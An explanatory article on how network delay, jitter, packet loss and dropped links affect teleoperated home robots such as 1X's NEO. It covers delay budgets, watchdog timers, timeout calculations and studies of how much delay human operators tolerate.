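# Network latency, dropped links and failed handovers in teleoperated home robots

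## What is a teleoperated home robot, and what does its remote link carry?

A teleoperated home robot does household chores while a human operator elsewhere controls its movements over the internet. The operator usually wears a virtual-reality headset, sees through the robot's cameras and moves the robot's arms by moving their own. The companies that make these robots want them to work alone one day, but their software can so far do only some of the housework. The operator does the rest over a network connection, which may slow down or fail while the robot is holding a wet glass.

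The main product of this kind is NEO, a soft-bodied humanoid about as tall as an adult, made by the American company 1X Technologies. *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025) announced it on 28 October 2025 at $20,000, or $499 a month by subscription. Fortune (2025) listed unloading the dishwasher among the simple jobs it could do, and moving a single mug from the rack to the shelf is enough to illustrate what the remote link does.

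### One mug, from the rack to the shelf

The loop begins with the cameras in the robot's head. According to 1X's product page, *NEO Home Robot*, NEO has two 8.85-megapixel fisheye cameras, which take 90 pictures a second, or one about every 11 milliseconds. Motion sensors in the limbs measure the velocity and acceleration of each part. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, describes tactile sensing and force control in the hands. An onboard computer collects all these readings.

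At full resolution and frame rate, the robot's two cameras would produce about 38 gigabits of raw data a second (17.7 million pixels at 24 bits each, 90 times a second), far more than a household connection can upload. Software therefore has to shrink and compress the video before sending it. According to the network guide for temi, a telepresence robot, a connection should have at least 2 megabits a second in each direction, and sessions may run into trouble below that.

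The operator at the other end sees the mug and reaches for it. 1X's operators use Quest 3 headsets and two hand-held motion controllers, according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*. The headset system tracks the controllers' position and rotation. Human and robot arms differ in length and in how their joints bend, so software must convert the operator's movement into one the robot can make. Engineers call this step retargeting. Hugging Face's *LeRobot documentation* describes the same arrangement in a free, open robotics toolkit, where one component streams data from the headset and another does the retargeting.

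Commands travel back to the robot over the same link and need little bandwidth. NEO has 75 independent joint movements, 44 of them in the hands. If the operator's station sent a 32-bit target for each one a hundred times a second, the commands would take about a quarter of a megabit per second. This figure and the one for raw video are calculated from the specification sheet, with an assumed command rate, and are not measurements of NEO's traffic. Video makes up most of the load, and it uses the home's upload capacity, which on many household connections is slower than download.

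The onboard controller comes last. It receives a target such as "right hand here, fingers closed" and works out how hard each motor must pull. Between commands, it repeatedly compares the joint readings with the target and corrects the difference without using the network. The robot also has to balance itself, since an operator holding two motion controllers can't set twelve leg joints one by one. 1X's *NEO Factory* (2026) describes an onboard Nvidia computer that runs safety-critical functions, perception and decision-making. The cameras record the fingers closing, the new picture travels to the headset, and the operator makes the next movement.

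The manual for BYODR, a system for driving robots over the internet, describes a link that carries instructions to the robot and returns status information and video. It calls for a connection that is reliable and secure, with as little delay as possible. A NEO operator seems to get no touch feedback over the link. The robot's hands can measure pressure, but Road to VR's writer noted that an ordinary headset gives no immediate sense of whether a surface is soft or fragile, and compared the work to pouring red wine with both hands numb. The operator judges the grip on the mug from video that is always slightly delayed.

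### Teleoperation, remote assistance and the vocabulary of a bad link

In teleoperation, a remote person directly controls the robot's movements from moment to moment, as in the mug example above. In remote assistance, the person answers questions or suggests a plan while the robot controls its own movements. For example, a robot that cannot determine where a gravy boat belongs might send a photograph, receive the answer "top shelf, left", and place it there by itself.

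If the connection drops, a robot under remote assistance gets no answer from its helper but can still finish the movement it has begun, whereas a teleoperated robot loses the operator who directs its every movement, perhaps while its arm is outstretched.

1X's wording blurs the distinction between remote assistance and teleoperation. The company writes that an expert can "remotely supervise" NEO or "guide" it through a chore, which sounds like remote assistance. But SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real* describes teleoperation, with an employee putting on a headset and taking control.

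The terms in the table below describe problems with the link and how the robot responds. Networks divide data into small packets, which travel separately and may arrive late, bunched together or not at all. The times in the examples are illustrative.

| Term | Meaning | At the dishwasher |
|---|---|---|
| One-way latency | The time a signal takes to travel from robot to operator, or from operator to robot | A plate starts to tilt, and the picture of it reaches the headset a tenth of a second later |
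| Round-trip delay | The time from an operator's movement until the operator sees its result, excluding the operator's own reaction time | The operator opens a hand and sees the robot let go of the mug a quarter of a second later |
| Jitter | Variation in latency from one packet to the next | Commands leave at even intervals but arrive in bunches, so the arm hesitates and then hurries |
| Packet loss | The share of packets that never arrive | Someone starts the microwave, the Wi-Fi falters, and the operator's picture breaks up for a moment |
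| Link loss | A gap in communication long enough that the robot must act without its operator | The router restarts while the robot holds a glass above a tiled floor |
| Handover | The transfer of control between the robot's own software and an operator, in either direction | The robot stacks plates alone, an operator takes over for the wine glasses, then gives control back |
| Fallback | Whatever the robot does by itself after link loss: stop, hold, put down, retreat or continue | The robot keeps its grip on the glass and stands still, or lowers the glass to the counter |
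| Minimal risk condition | The driverless car term for the stable, stopped state a vehicle reaches when it cannot continue its trip | The nearest equivalent is a robot standing steadily with empty hands, clear of the open dishwasher door |

### NEO and its Expert Mode

1X's NEO robot works by itself by default, but for a chore it does not know, the owner can book a 1X employee to guide it through the job. 1X calls this feature Expert Mode. *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, describes how a session works. The owner sets a time and then gives the expert access with a spoken command or through the phone app. While the expert is connected, the rings of light where the robot's ears would be show a different colour. The experts work in the United States and see the home from roughly an adult's eye height. 1X promises to blur people in the picture, and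 owners can mark rooms that the robot may not enter.

Owners can also drive the robot themselves from anywhere in the world, using the app and a headset. The specification sheet lists Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and 5G for the link but gives no figure for delay.

1X limits what its NEO robot may handle. SMARTmania reports that the company is blocking cooking altogether at the start, and 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, told the Wall Street Journal that NEO cannot pick up very heavy, hot or sharp things. The robot should therefore not be holding a knife or a hot pan if its connection drops, though it could still be holding a plate or a glass.

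Joanna Stern's October 2025 trial for the Wall Street Journal is the best-known public test of 1X's NEO. Daring Fireball's *Joanna Stern on the 1X Neo* (2025) quotes her account that the robot took two minutes to fold a shirt and nearly toppled over while closing the dishwasher. SMARTmania reports that it took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the refrigerator. A person in a headset controlled every task, and Fortune and SlashGear both report that NEO did none on its own.

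The test shows that the robot's hands and arms can do such chores, slowly, when a human supplies the judgement. It provides little evidence about household connections. SlashGear reports that it took place at 1X's headquarters, and the accounts of it don't include a measurement of delay. Road to VR's writer guessed that there was "probably also a fair bit of latency", but caution, the missing sense of touch and the robot's balance could each explain the slowness too.

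The more often a robot needs a remote operator, the more a bad link matters to its owner. Børnich said in the same interview that NEO would do most things in the home autonomously when it shipped in 2026, though the quality would vary at first. Daring Fireball's writer did not believe him and called the product a scam. Crowe (2025) argued in a trade press article, *Teleop, not autonomy, is the path for 1X's NEO humanoid*, that 1X should sell the teleoperation itself, as a way for cleaners to work in houses miles away, and let autonomy come later. Under that plan, the robot would need a good connection the whole time it was doing paid work.

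Progress since then supports Børnich on the direction of change, but not yet on its extent. SMARTmania reports that in January 2026 1X presented a model meant to take over tasks that had needed an expert. The model generates a short video of the chore and turns it into movement. It needed twelve seconds of computing for five seconds of motion, and it still had difficulty pouring.

Figure, a rival company, published results on 17 September 2026 from 30 homes that were new to its robots. The robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds, and they completed the whole task in 56% of trials, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* adds that the robots worked without direct human intervention, and that the figures are the company's own and have not been peer reviewed. If the figures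 are accurate, a remote operator would still have had work to do in the other 44% of trials.

A home robot can still depend on the network when it works autonomously. SMARTmania reports that NEO, when working alone, sometimes sends part of its sensor data to 1X's servers to complete a chore. A router failure might therefore interrupt the robot's work even when no one is steering it.

### How far the robots had got by late 2026

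Very few people outside the industry had lived with one. 1X says it took 10,000 preorders in five days, each with a refundable $200 deposit. At the end of April 2026 it announced full production at a factory in Hayward, California, with an initial capacity of 10,000 robots a year. Its own staff received the first robots to test at home. The company told customers that some would receive their robots in 2026 and others later. heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* gave the end of 2026 as the target for the first private deliveries. Customers outside the United States will have to wait until 2027 at the earliest.

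In an article written after 24 September 2026, Market Business News still described NEO as on preorder and its delivery dates as company plans. None of these accounts reports a robot in a paying customer's home. 1X may have records of dropped sessions from its employees' houses, but outsiders have only demonstrations as evidence, so most of the evidence on delay and link loss has to come from laboratories, remote surgery and remote driving.

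Other makers rely on operators too. The Chinese company Unitree has told customers that most tasks will require teleoperation while its robots learn, according to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*. Tesla used remote operators for part of what its Optimus robots did at an October 2024 company event, where the robots served drinks and chatted with guests. Neither example is a household service with operators on call, and NEO's Expert Mode is the closest to one.

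### A slow link, a dead link and an empty chair

When the link is slow, the operator still controls the robot, but with a delay. An operator moving a mug towards a shelf sees it touch and sends a command to stop, but the picture was already old when it arrived, and the command takes time to travel back. At a hand speed of 20 centimetres a second and a round-trip delay of half a second, the mug would travel 10 centimetres further than the operator intended, plus the distance it covers while the operator reacts.

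The link can also drop completely. If the router restarts, or the robot carries the plates into a corner that the Wi-Fi does not reach, commands stop arriving. The onboard controller must detect the loss and choose a fallback. A two-legged robot's motors must work continuously even to keep it standing still. SlashGear mentions a Tesla robot that collapsed on camera in December 2025 after its operator "apparently disconnected". Nobody has confirmed the cause, and the robot was not doing a household chore, but a fallback ought to prevent this kind of collapse.

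In the remaining case, the link works but no operator is available. NEO might be unloading the dishwasher on its own when it finds a lid stuck to its pan, with the door open and the lower rack pulled out over the kitchen floor. Expert Mode runs on appointments, so help may be hours away, however fast the connection is. Likewise, if the network fails for a minute and the expert has another booking, the robot may come back online still holding the glass, with nobody controlling it. Jang and colleagues describe how an owner schedules an expert, but not what the robot does when a session is cut off in the middle of a job.

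## Where does delay come from, and how does a robot detect a lost link?

An operator sees the result of each hand movement late because many short waits add up, and only some of them happen on the internet. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026), an analysis of more than 200,000 hours of robot data collection, puts the total feedback delay in a formula:

T_total = T_ctrl + T_proc + max(T_i) + T_video

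T_ctrl is the time a command takes to reach the robot, and T_proc is the time the robot's software takes to process it. T_i is the response time of each body part the task needs, and T_video is the time the picture takes to get back to the operator. Only the slowest body part counts, since the task has to wait for it. If the robot's wrist responds in 50 milliseconds (ms) and its waist in 200 ms, an operator who needs both to reach a high shelf waits 200 ms for them to respond.

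### A delay budget for one movement

1X gives no delay figure for NEO, so the budget below combines laboratory measurements with figures for an American home connection.

*TeleMultiStream* (Lv, Hu and colleagues, 2026) timed video from a robot's cameras to a VR headset over a wired laboratory network. With three cameras running at 30 frames a second, the median delay between an event and its appearance in the headset was 88 ms. Encoding (compressing) the main camera's frame took 9 ms, decoding it took 9 ms, and drawing it took less than 2 ms. Much of the rest was waiting, because a camera takes a new frame only every 33 ms and a screen also refreshes at fixed intervals. The same encoding hardware took 31 ms when it adjusted its clock speed automatically instead of running at its maximum.

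Cheaper cameras can be much slower. In a robotics forum post, *Where does latency in WebRTC video streaming come from?*, the developers of a remote-video product measured a total delay of 150 to 180 ms in their own streams, which used WebRTC, a free standard for live video. The camera and its USB connection accounted for about 100 ms. The jitter buffer, which briefly stores incoming video at the receiving end to even out irregular arrivals, added about 10 ms.

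*ExtremControl* (2026) gives a breakdown for the command side. In a laboratory, a humanoid robot began to follow an operator in VR equipment after 64 ms. Tracking the operator and sending the data by wireless took 16 ms, and computing and wired transmission took less than 2. The robot's joints needed another 46 ms to catch up with their targets, a figure that comes from simulation. For slow movements, the paper approximates the joints' lag as

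lag ≈ 2(1 − η) / ω

where ω describes how stiffly the controller pulls a joint towards its target, in radians a second, and η is the share of the target's speed that the controller passes to the motors in advance. With ω at 10 and η at 0, the lag is 200 ms. Raising η to 0.9 cuts it to 20 ms, before the wait for the next control update. A robot with soft joints, as a home robot may need for safety, has a lower ω and will lag more unless its controller compensates.

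Delay on the internet route depends on the provider. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* covers speed tests on American home internet that runs over mobile networks. T-Mobile had the lowest median latency in the second quarter of 2026, at 46 ms. These tests measure the round trip, so half of that figure counts toward the delay budget in each direction.

| Stage | Delay (ms) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 33 | One frame interval at 30 frames a second |
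| Video encoding | 9 | Lv and colleagues, laboratory |
| Home Wi-Fi, outbound | 5 | Assumed, for a quiet radio channel |
| Internet route to the operator | 23 | Half of the 46 ms in IEEE ComSoc |
| Jitter buffer | 10 | *Where does latency in WebRTC video streaming come from?* |
| Decoding | 9 | Lv and colleagues, laboratory |
| Display | 13 | Drawing, plus one refresh of an assumed 90 Hz screen |
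| Command return | 44 | 16 for tracking and headset wireless, 23 for the internet, 5 for home Wi-Fi |
| Motor response | 46 | *ExtremControl*, simulation |
| Total | 192 | Calculated |

The total is close to what the robot maker Pollen Robotics measured on a complete system in good network conditions. Its *Latency and network insights* gives 74 ms from the operator's hand to the gripper and 135 ms from the camera to the headset, or 209 ms together.

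Other systems are far slower on an equally good network. *Cybernetic Android Avatar "Yui"* (2026) describes a human-like robot whose operator connected to it over two different mobile networks. The average ping, the time for a small test message to go out and back, was about 40 ms, and no packets were lost. Yet the video arrived 450 ms late and the robot's arm moved 870 ms after the operator's, for a round-trip delay of 1.3 seconds. The paper suggests buffering, motor speed limits and an extra software step as possible reasons the arm was slower than the jaw.

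A ping is therefore a poor guide to the delay an operator will experience, and makers' figures can also leave out part of it. *HuMiT* (2026) reports about 20 ms for a humanoid, but this excludes the time taken to sense the operator and move the robot. In *MIRROR* (2026), commands reached the robot after 55 ms on average, but the robot visibly moved only after 170 to 250 ms. WebRTC's built-in statistics cover the network, encoding and decoding but not the camera or the screen, according to BlogGeek.me.

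### Why the slowest packets matter most

Wi-Fi, the internet route and the jitter buffer make up about a third of the 192 ms. That share is modest because the budget uses typical values. On an evening when the network is congested, network latency can exceed everything else in the table. Zhang, Liu and Kim (2026) name it as a primary cause of delay in headset teleoperation.

The average delay can look excellent even when some packets arrive very late. If 99 of every 100 packets arrive in 20 ms and the other takes 400 ms, the average is 24 ms, but a robot that receives 100 commands a second gets a late one every second. Video suffers more because each frame is split across many packets. At 8 megabits a second and 30 frames a second, a frame needs about 28 packets, and the headset cannot show the whole frame until all of them arrive. If one packet in 100 were late at random, about a quarter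 of frames would be late. Real delays come in clusters, so fewer frames are late, but they tend to be consecutive and the operator sees the video stall.

The best home measurements come from video gaming. In *BLADE*, Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied a service that runs games on a distant server and sends the player live video. Over a year, they followed 336 million frames through 200 volunteers' Wi-Fi access points. Delay between the server and the access point stayed below 200 ms for 99.99% of frames, but total delay, including the last few metres of Wi-Fi, could exceed a second.

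The researchers then looked at frames that took more than 200 ms even though the wired route was working well. In 86% of these cases, the access point had gone at least 200 ms without delivering a single packet to the player. The delay came from waiting for a turn to transmit rather than from distance or slow transmission, since the longest single transmission took 7.5 ms. Wi-Fi devices share a radio channel without a central schedule, so each one counts down a random number of quiet moments before it transmits. After a collision, a device picks its number from a range twice as large, and its countdown pauses whenever another device is transmitting. On a busy channel, a device can wait hundreds of milliseconds to send data that takes only a few milliseconds to transmit.

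Neighbours' access points make this worse. The share of late frames rose from 0.08% with two access points nearby to 1.34% with eight or more, so a robot in a block of flats would probably have a worse link than one in a detached house. The figures for December 2022 and December 2024 were similar, so newer equipment had not solved the problem.

These results apply only partly to a robot. Guo and colleagues measured traffic towards the player, which is the direction a robot's commands take. The robot's video goes the other way, and the robot must compete for the channel to send it. A robot also moves in and out of good reception, while a games console usually stays in one place.

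Packets can also get lost. The *2023 Fixed Measuring Broadband America Report* from the FCC, the US communications regulator, sorts customers by whether they lose less than 0.4% of packets at peak times, between 0.4% and 1%, or more. In the 28-packet example, even a 0.4% loss rate would mean that about one frame in ten loses a packet, before any repair.

Complete outages are harder to quantify. *Less is More* (2026), a four-month study of 99 home connections in Chicago, notes that spikes in delay can disrupt a service without cutting it off. Guo and colleagues counted gaps of a fifth of a second, and their figures do not include a rate for outages lasting seconds or minutes, such as those caused by a router restarting.

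### What the operator sees as the link gets worse

On a weak link, a live video system can keep the picture intact or keep it on time, but not both. A film streaming service buffers several seconds of video in advance, so viewers rarely notice a gap. An operator can't use video that is several seconds old, so teleoperation software keeps its buffers tiny and discards old frames. In Lv and colleagues' system, only one frame waits for the encoder at any time, and a newer frame replaces it.

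Upload capacity is the first limit. Median upload speeds for the three American services in the IEEE ComSoc article ranged from 10 to 18 megabits a second in the second quarter of 2026, and all three had fallen by at least 14% since the first quarter. Lv and colleagues' two three-camera settings had targets of 16 and 46 megabits a second. At median speeds, only T-Mobile could carry the lower setting, with almost no capacity left for the rest of the household, and none of the three could carry the higher one.

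The sender therefore has to compress the video more when capacity falls, and the operator first loses fine detail, such as the rim of a glass. Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer (2026) varied picture quality and delay separately in a remote-driving simulator, using video at 500 or 2,000 kilobits a second and adding 100 or 300 ms of delay. Their system took about 413 ms from camera to screen before they added any delay.

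To save capacity, a video encoder sends a complete frame, called a keyframe, only occasionally, and between keyframes it sends only the changes from one frame to the next. If some of those changes go missing, the decoder cannot build the frames that follow, and the picture freezes. The receiver can request the missing packet again, which takes at least one more trip across the network, or it can request a new keyframe and show a still picture until that arrives. Frequent keyframes shorten the freeze but use more capacity. A participant in the WebRTC forum discussion warned that if a keyframe packet goes missing and the software has no recovery strategy, the wait may last several seconds.

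Delayed video is easy to overlook when it still plays smoothly. If the sender transmits video faster than the link can carry it, frames wait in a queue and the delay grows. One developer in the same discussion described a live stream that sometimes fell several seconds behind, though nobody established the cause. When the operator and the robot are both still, the operator cannot notice the delay unless the headset displays the age of the picture.

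### Heartbeats and the watchdog timer

The robot's software can only infer a lost link from the absence of messages. If the operator's station sent commands only when the operator moved, the software couldn't tell a motionless operator from a lost link. The station therefore sends a small message, called a heartbeat, at fixed intervals, whether or not anything has changed. A steady stream of commands can serve the same purpose.

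The watchdog timer is a clock on the robot that each valid command resets to zero. If it reaches a set limit, called the timeout, the controller starts the fallback. With 100 commands a second and a timeout of 200 ms, the robot tolerates about 20 missing commands in a row. The timer should run on the controller that drives the motors, since a timer inside the networking program would stop if that program crashed.

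The heartbeat also has to come from the same program that tracks the operator's hands. If a relay server between the operator and the robot sends it instead, the heartbeats might continue after the operator's headset has crashed, and the robot would act as if someone were still in control.

### Failures that a simple timer misses

A basic watchdog timer runs out only when commands stop arriving on time, so it doesn't detect frozen video if commands are still getting through. The operator might see a mug standing safely on the shelf and move on to the next job while the mug is still in the robot's hand.

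The remedy is to include in each command a record of which observation the operator could see. LiveKit, which makes software for live video and robot data, describes a suitable method. The robot stamps each outgoing observation with the time on its own clock, and the reply includes a copy of that stamp. When the reply arrives, the robot subtracts the stamp from the current time to calculate the delay around the whole loop. In the budget above, this delay would normally be about 150 ms. If it climbs to 500 ms or a second, the operator is working from an old picture, even if the commands themselves are recent.

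LiveKit describes this mainly for software that controls a robot remotely. With a human operator, the station would have to copy the timestamp of the last frame the headset displayed, because a frame can arrive and then get stuck before it reaches the screen. The timestamp also has to record when the frame was captured. Otherwise, a faulty camera driver that repeats one old frame could give each repeat a new time.

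Echoed stamps also reveal a link that has failed in only one direction. The basic watchdog detects a failure on the path from operator to robot, but not on the path back. When the path to the robot fails, the operator may still see perfect video of a robot that no longer responds. An echoed stamp has to travel both ways, so either failure stops new stamps from coming back.

Old commands can also be dangerous when they arrive in a burst. After a one-second gap, 100 commands may be waiting in a queue. Some internet protocols, including the widely used TCP, deliver everything in its original order, so all 100 arrive almost at once. The first one resets the watchdog, and the link seems to have recovered. The arm may then rush through a second of outdated movement, or replay it at normal speed and stay a second behind the operator.

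Lv and colleagues' system sends hand positions over UDP, a protocol that does not resend lost packets, and its sender skips missed updates instead of sending them later in a burst. Packets can still pile up in an access point, so the robot should reject any command that is older than a set limit or was sent before one it has already accepted. Even the newest command can be unsafe after a gap in commands. If the operator's hand moved 30 centimetres during the gap, the robot's hand would lunge the same distance unless the controller limits its speed.

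To work out a command's age, the robot has to compare its own clock with the operator's. Lv and colleagues estimate the difference by sending a request to the robot and noting the robot's time in the reply:

clock difference ≈ T_robot − (t₀ + t₁) / 2

Here t₀ is when the headset sent the request and t₁ is when it received the reply. The formula assumes that both directions take equally long. If the request takes 20 ms and the reply takes 60 ms, the estimate is wrong by 20 ms, which is acceptable for a limit of several hundred milliseconds. LiveKit's echoed timestamps avoid this error because the robot compares two readings of its own clock.

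### How long should the timeout be?

A moving hand keeps going until the watchdog runs out, and then it needs some distance to brake. At speed v, with timeout T and braking a, it travels

distance = v × T + v² / (2a)

A robot hand reaching briskly at 0.5 m/s, with a timeout of 200 ms and braking at 5 m/s², travels 10 cm before it starts to brake and another 2.5 cm while braking. The table shows the same movement with other timeouts.

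| Timeout (ms) | Travel before braking (cm) | Total travel (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 100 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 200 | 10 | 12.5 |
| 500 | 25 | 27.5 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 52.5 |

These calculations are for a hand that keeps moving at its last speed. If each command instead gives a position to reach, the hand stops at the last position it received, usually within a few centimetres. The full calculated distance still applies to parts that follow speed commands, as wheels and legs often do and some arms do.

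A very short timeout would stop the robot during ordinary Wi-Fi trouble, even though it looks safest in the table. Guo and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of how often. An hour of video at 60 frames a second contains 216,000 frames. About 170 would be late with two access points nearby, and about 2,900 with eight or more. If each gap made ten frames late, a robot with a 200 ms timeout would stop about 17 times an hour in the quieter home and 290 times in the crowded one, or once every 12 seconds. The ten is a guess, and gaming uses far more data than robot commands do, so the true rates could be very different. An owner in a crowded building would accept a 200 ms timeout only if the true rate were much lower. Stopping also carries risks if the robot is holding something.

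Designers can also limit how far the hand travels by limiting its speed. If the hand must stop within 5 centimetres, it can move at up to about 22 centimetres a second with a 200 ms timeout, or about 10 with a 500 ms timeout. A robot could therefore use a long timeout while it slowly lowers a glass into a rack and a short one while it quickly swings an empty arm across the kitchen.

The robot could also slow down before the link fails. LiveKit recommends watching jitter and round-trip time, which rise as a connection gets worse, before data goes missing. A hand that has already slowed to 10 centimetres a second travels only about 2 centimetres during a 200 ms timeout. Some failures give no warning, such as when someone unplugs the router, so the timeout still has to be short enough for the fastest movement the robot is allowed to make.

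## How much delay can an operator work with?

An operator can work with a delay of several seconds by stopping after each movement and waiting for the picture to catch up. In *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay* (1963), Sheridan and Ferrell of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology timed people doing a simple task with a remote manipulator, a mechanical arm that follows the operator's hand. Ferrell's *Remote manipulation with transmission delay* (1965) added complex tasks and found that most operators, without being told to, moved, held still until they could see where the arm had ended up, and moved again. Ferrell called this strategy "move-and-wait".

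The strategy makes completion time predictable. In its simplest form, the relationship is

T = T₀ + N × D

where T₀ is the time the task takes without delay, N is the number of times the operator has to wait, and D is the round-trip delay. If hanging up a mug takes 6 seconds and includes four waits, a delay of half a second makes it 8 seconds, and a delay of two seconds makes it 14. N depends on the task and the operator, which is why both papers could predict the time with delay from measurements made without any.

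The number of waits, N, rises with the precision of the job. If each movement made without feedback misses by up to a tenth of its length, a 40-centimetre reach ends up to 4 centimetres off, which is accurate enough to put a mug on an empty shelf. Hanging the mug on a hook takes one more wait, because the operator has to look and then correct the error with a second movement, which ends within 4 millimetres of the target.

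Move-and-wait also works only for tasks the operator can pause. An operator can pause while reaching for a mug on a counter, but not while pouring water from a jug, because the water keeps flowing.

### Fitts's law with a delay

The delays in the 1960s experiments lasted several seconds, far longer than a working home connection normally causes. *Lag as a Determinant of Human Performance in Interactive Systems* (MacKenzie and Ware, 1993) tested delays of 8, 25, 75 and 225 ms with eight experienced mouse users, who moved a cursor onto targets of different widths and distances. Average movement time rose from 911 ms at the shortest delay to 1,059 ms at 75 ms and 1,493 ms at 225 ms. The error rate was 3.6% at the shortest delay and 11.3% at the longest.

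Their model builds on Fitts's law, a formula from 1954 for how long people take to hit a target. The law first converts the target's distance A and width W into an index of difficulty, measured in bits:

ID = log₂(A / W + 1)

Without delay, each additional bit adds a fixed amount of time. MacKenzie and Ware reasoned that people reach a target in a series of smaller movements, each of which narrows the remaining error, and that delay should therefore add time at every step. Their fitted equation, in milliseconds, is

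movement time = 230 + (169 + LAG) × ID

The 230 is a fixed time for any movement, the 169 is the time added by each bit of difficulty when there is no delay, and LAG is the time between a hand movement and its appearance on the screen. The researchers adjusted W for how widely each person's attempts scattered. The equation accounted for 93.5% of the variation in their data, compared with 89.8% for a version in which delay added the same amount of time to every movement.

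For a 30-centimetre reach to a mug handle 2 centimetres wide, A / W + 1 is 16, so the difficulty is 4 bits. With a delay of 50 ms, the predicted time is 230 + 219 × 4, or 1,106 ms. With 200 ms, it is 1,706 ms. The extra 150 ms of delay adds 600 ms because the delay is multiplied by the number of bits. If the target is a stretch of shelf 10 centimetres wide, the difficulty is 2 bits and the same increase in delay adds only 300 ms.

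These times are for a mouse on a flat screen, and a robot hand will take much longer. Ware and Balakrishnan, in *Reaching for objects in VR displays*, found the same multiplying effect when people reached for objects in a three-dimensional display. Delay in tracking the hand was critical, while delay in tracking the head had relatively little effect on performance. A home robot's designer might therefore give hand commands priority over head tracking, although MacKenzie and Ware cite reports that lag in a headset can cause motion sickness.

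### Surgery simulators

Surgery has the longest series of experiments on delay in fine two-handed work. In *Determination of the latency effects on surgical performance* (Xu, Perez and colleagues, 2014), 16 medical students cut tissue and drove a needle on a robotic surgery simulator. They worked with delays from 0 to 1,000 ms, in steps of 100 ms and in random order, without knowing the length of each delay. Completion time, instrument movement and errors all increased with delay, and an exponential curve closely fitted the average times and movements.

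All the students judged delays of up to 300 ms to be safe. Between 66 and 75% accepted delays of 400 to 500 ms, which are already tiring according to the paper, and fewer than 20% accepted 800 ms or more.

Other surgical studies give different limits. Rayman, Primak and colleagues concluded from laboratory experiments that surgery over a satellite link with a delay of about 600 ms was feasible (*Effects of latency on telesurgery*). *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Effects of Network Quality of Service* (Zhang, Roodabeh and Alemzadeh, 2026) cites studies in which delays of 50 to 135 ms already hindered surgeons. These results can both be right, because a surgeon can perform measurably worse and still finish the task.

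### Robot hands in recent experiments

*Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* reports the most direct recent test of reaching. Operators moved a simulated robot hand to random positions and orientations as quickly as they could, with ten trials for each combination of target size and delay. The simulation itself had a delay of about 33 ms. For a target 2 centimetres across, average completion time was about 13 seconds with no added delay, 26 seconds with 200 ms added and 62 seconds with 800 ms added.

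Dividing the additional time by the additional delay gives N in the move-and-wait formula. N is 65 at 200 ms and 61 at 800 ms, so time grew roughly linearly with delay. The operators did not necessarily stop 60 times, since slower movement, overshooting and backtracking also add time, so N is better understood here as the task's sensitivity to delay. In the same paper, the figure for the gripper alone is much lower. Each additional 100 ms of gripper delay adds about 200 ms to picking up and placing an object, so N is 2, because the gripper opens once and closes once.

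Zhang, Roodabeh and Alemzadeh's experiment is the closest to two-handed housework. Fifteen engineering students sat at a surgeon's console and controlled two simulated grippers. They picked up a peg with one, passed it to the other in mid-air and placed it on a pole. The researchers delayed the commands but not the video. The table shows the results at each average delay, with N calculated from the times.

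| Added delay (ms) | Time per peg (s) | N | Time to bring the second gripper to the peg (s) | Collisions in 90 transfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.1 | – | 5.6 | 0 to 3 |
| 100 | 27.1 | 50 | 7.4 | 6 |
| 300 | 34.1 | 40 | 8.8 | 14 |
| 500 | 47.9 | 52 | 12.9 | 26 |

Across all the network problems in the experiment, about 70% of the collisions happened as the second gripper approached the peg. An operator passing a wet glass from one robot hand to the other would face the same difficulty. Recoverable drops peaked at 18 with a 300 ms delay and fell to 12 at 500 ms, though few drops in a tiled kitchen would be recoverable. The researchers attribute the decrease to people moving more cautiously when the delay was severe.

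With an N of 50, an increase in delay from 200 to 500 ms would add 15 seconds to each item, or seven and a half minutes to a dishwasher load of 30 items. This is only a calculation, and plates are easier to place than pegs, but it suggests that a poor connection would make the robot noticeably slow to its owner well before it made the work impossible.

Operators can work with more delay when the objects are simple. *TEAR* (Zhang, Liu and Li, 2026) tested a small robot arm that moved oranges onto a plate in simulation, and found that longer delay mainly made the job slower. In a physical version with toy ducks, the round-trip delay for commands changed every eight seconds between about 50, 250 and 500 ms, and at the worst level no commands arrived at all. When commands stopped, the arm held its last position and the ducks stayed where they were. The operator still finished all ten trials,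 in 28 seconds on average, but with so few trials the true success rate could be as low as about 72%.

Software can also offset much of the effect of delay by showing the operator a prediction. In *Visual-Haptic Model Mediated Teleoperation for Remote Ultrasound* (2025), 15 people scanned blood vessels through a robot, and with a preview image their completion time and effort did not differ significantly between no delay and a delay of 500 ms. The preview helped most when people were searching for a vessel and made little difference to timing when they were sweeping along one. A home robot could offer a similar preview of where its own hand will be, but predicting how a towel will fall would be much harder.

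### The 300 ms figure from remote driving

The 300 ms limit that often appears in discussions of teleoperation comes from a driving simulator. Neumeier and colleagues (2019) had 28 people drive with no added delay, 150 ms or 300 ms, in scenarios that included a course of traffic cones, parking and a double curve. According to the summary in *Driving Through the Network* (Trautmannsheimer and colleagues, 2026), a delay of 150 ms did not significantly impair driving. At 300 ms driving was clearly worse, particularly among the cones, but people often coped in simple or slow scenarios.

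*Measuring the Feasibility of Teleoperated Driving in Mobile Networks* (Neumeier, 2019), a set of conference slides, lists 300 ms as tolerable on the basis of a user study, next to a maximum requirement of 250 ms. However, 300 ms is also reported as a delay that makes driving worse. Quoting it as a safe limit leaves out the scenarios, and the experiment did not involve robot hands.

Trautmannsheimer and colleagues' own results show that the 300 ms figure means little without its context. Their simulator had a built-in delay of 413 ms, which already exceeded it. With another 300 ms added and reasonably clear video, the 25 participants drove at practically the same speed as in the best condition. With the same delay and poor video, the researchers could no longer show that the speeds were equivalent. Participants made more steering corrections with 300 ms of added delay than with 100 ms. They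 also crashed 2.3 times as often, but crashes were so rare that the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.7 to 7.6.

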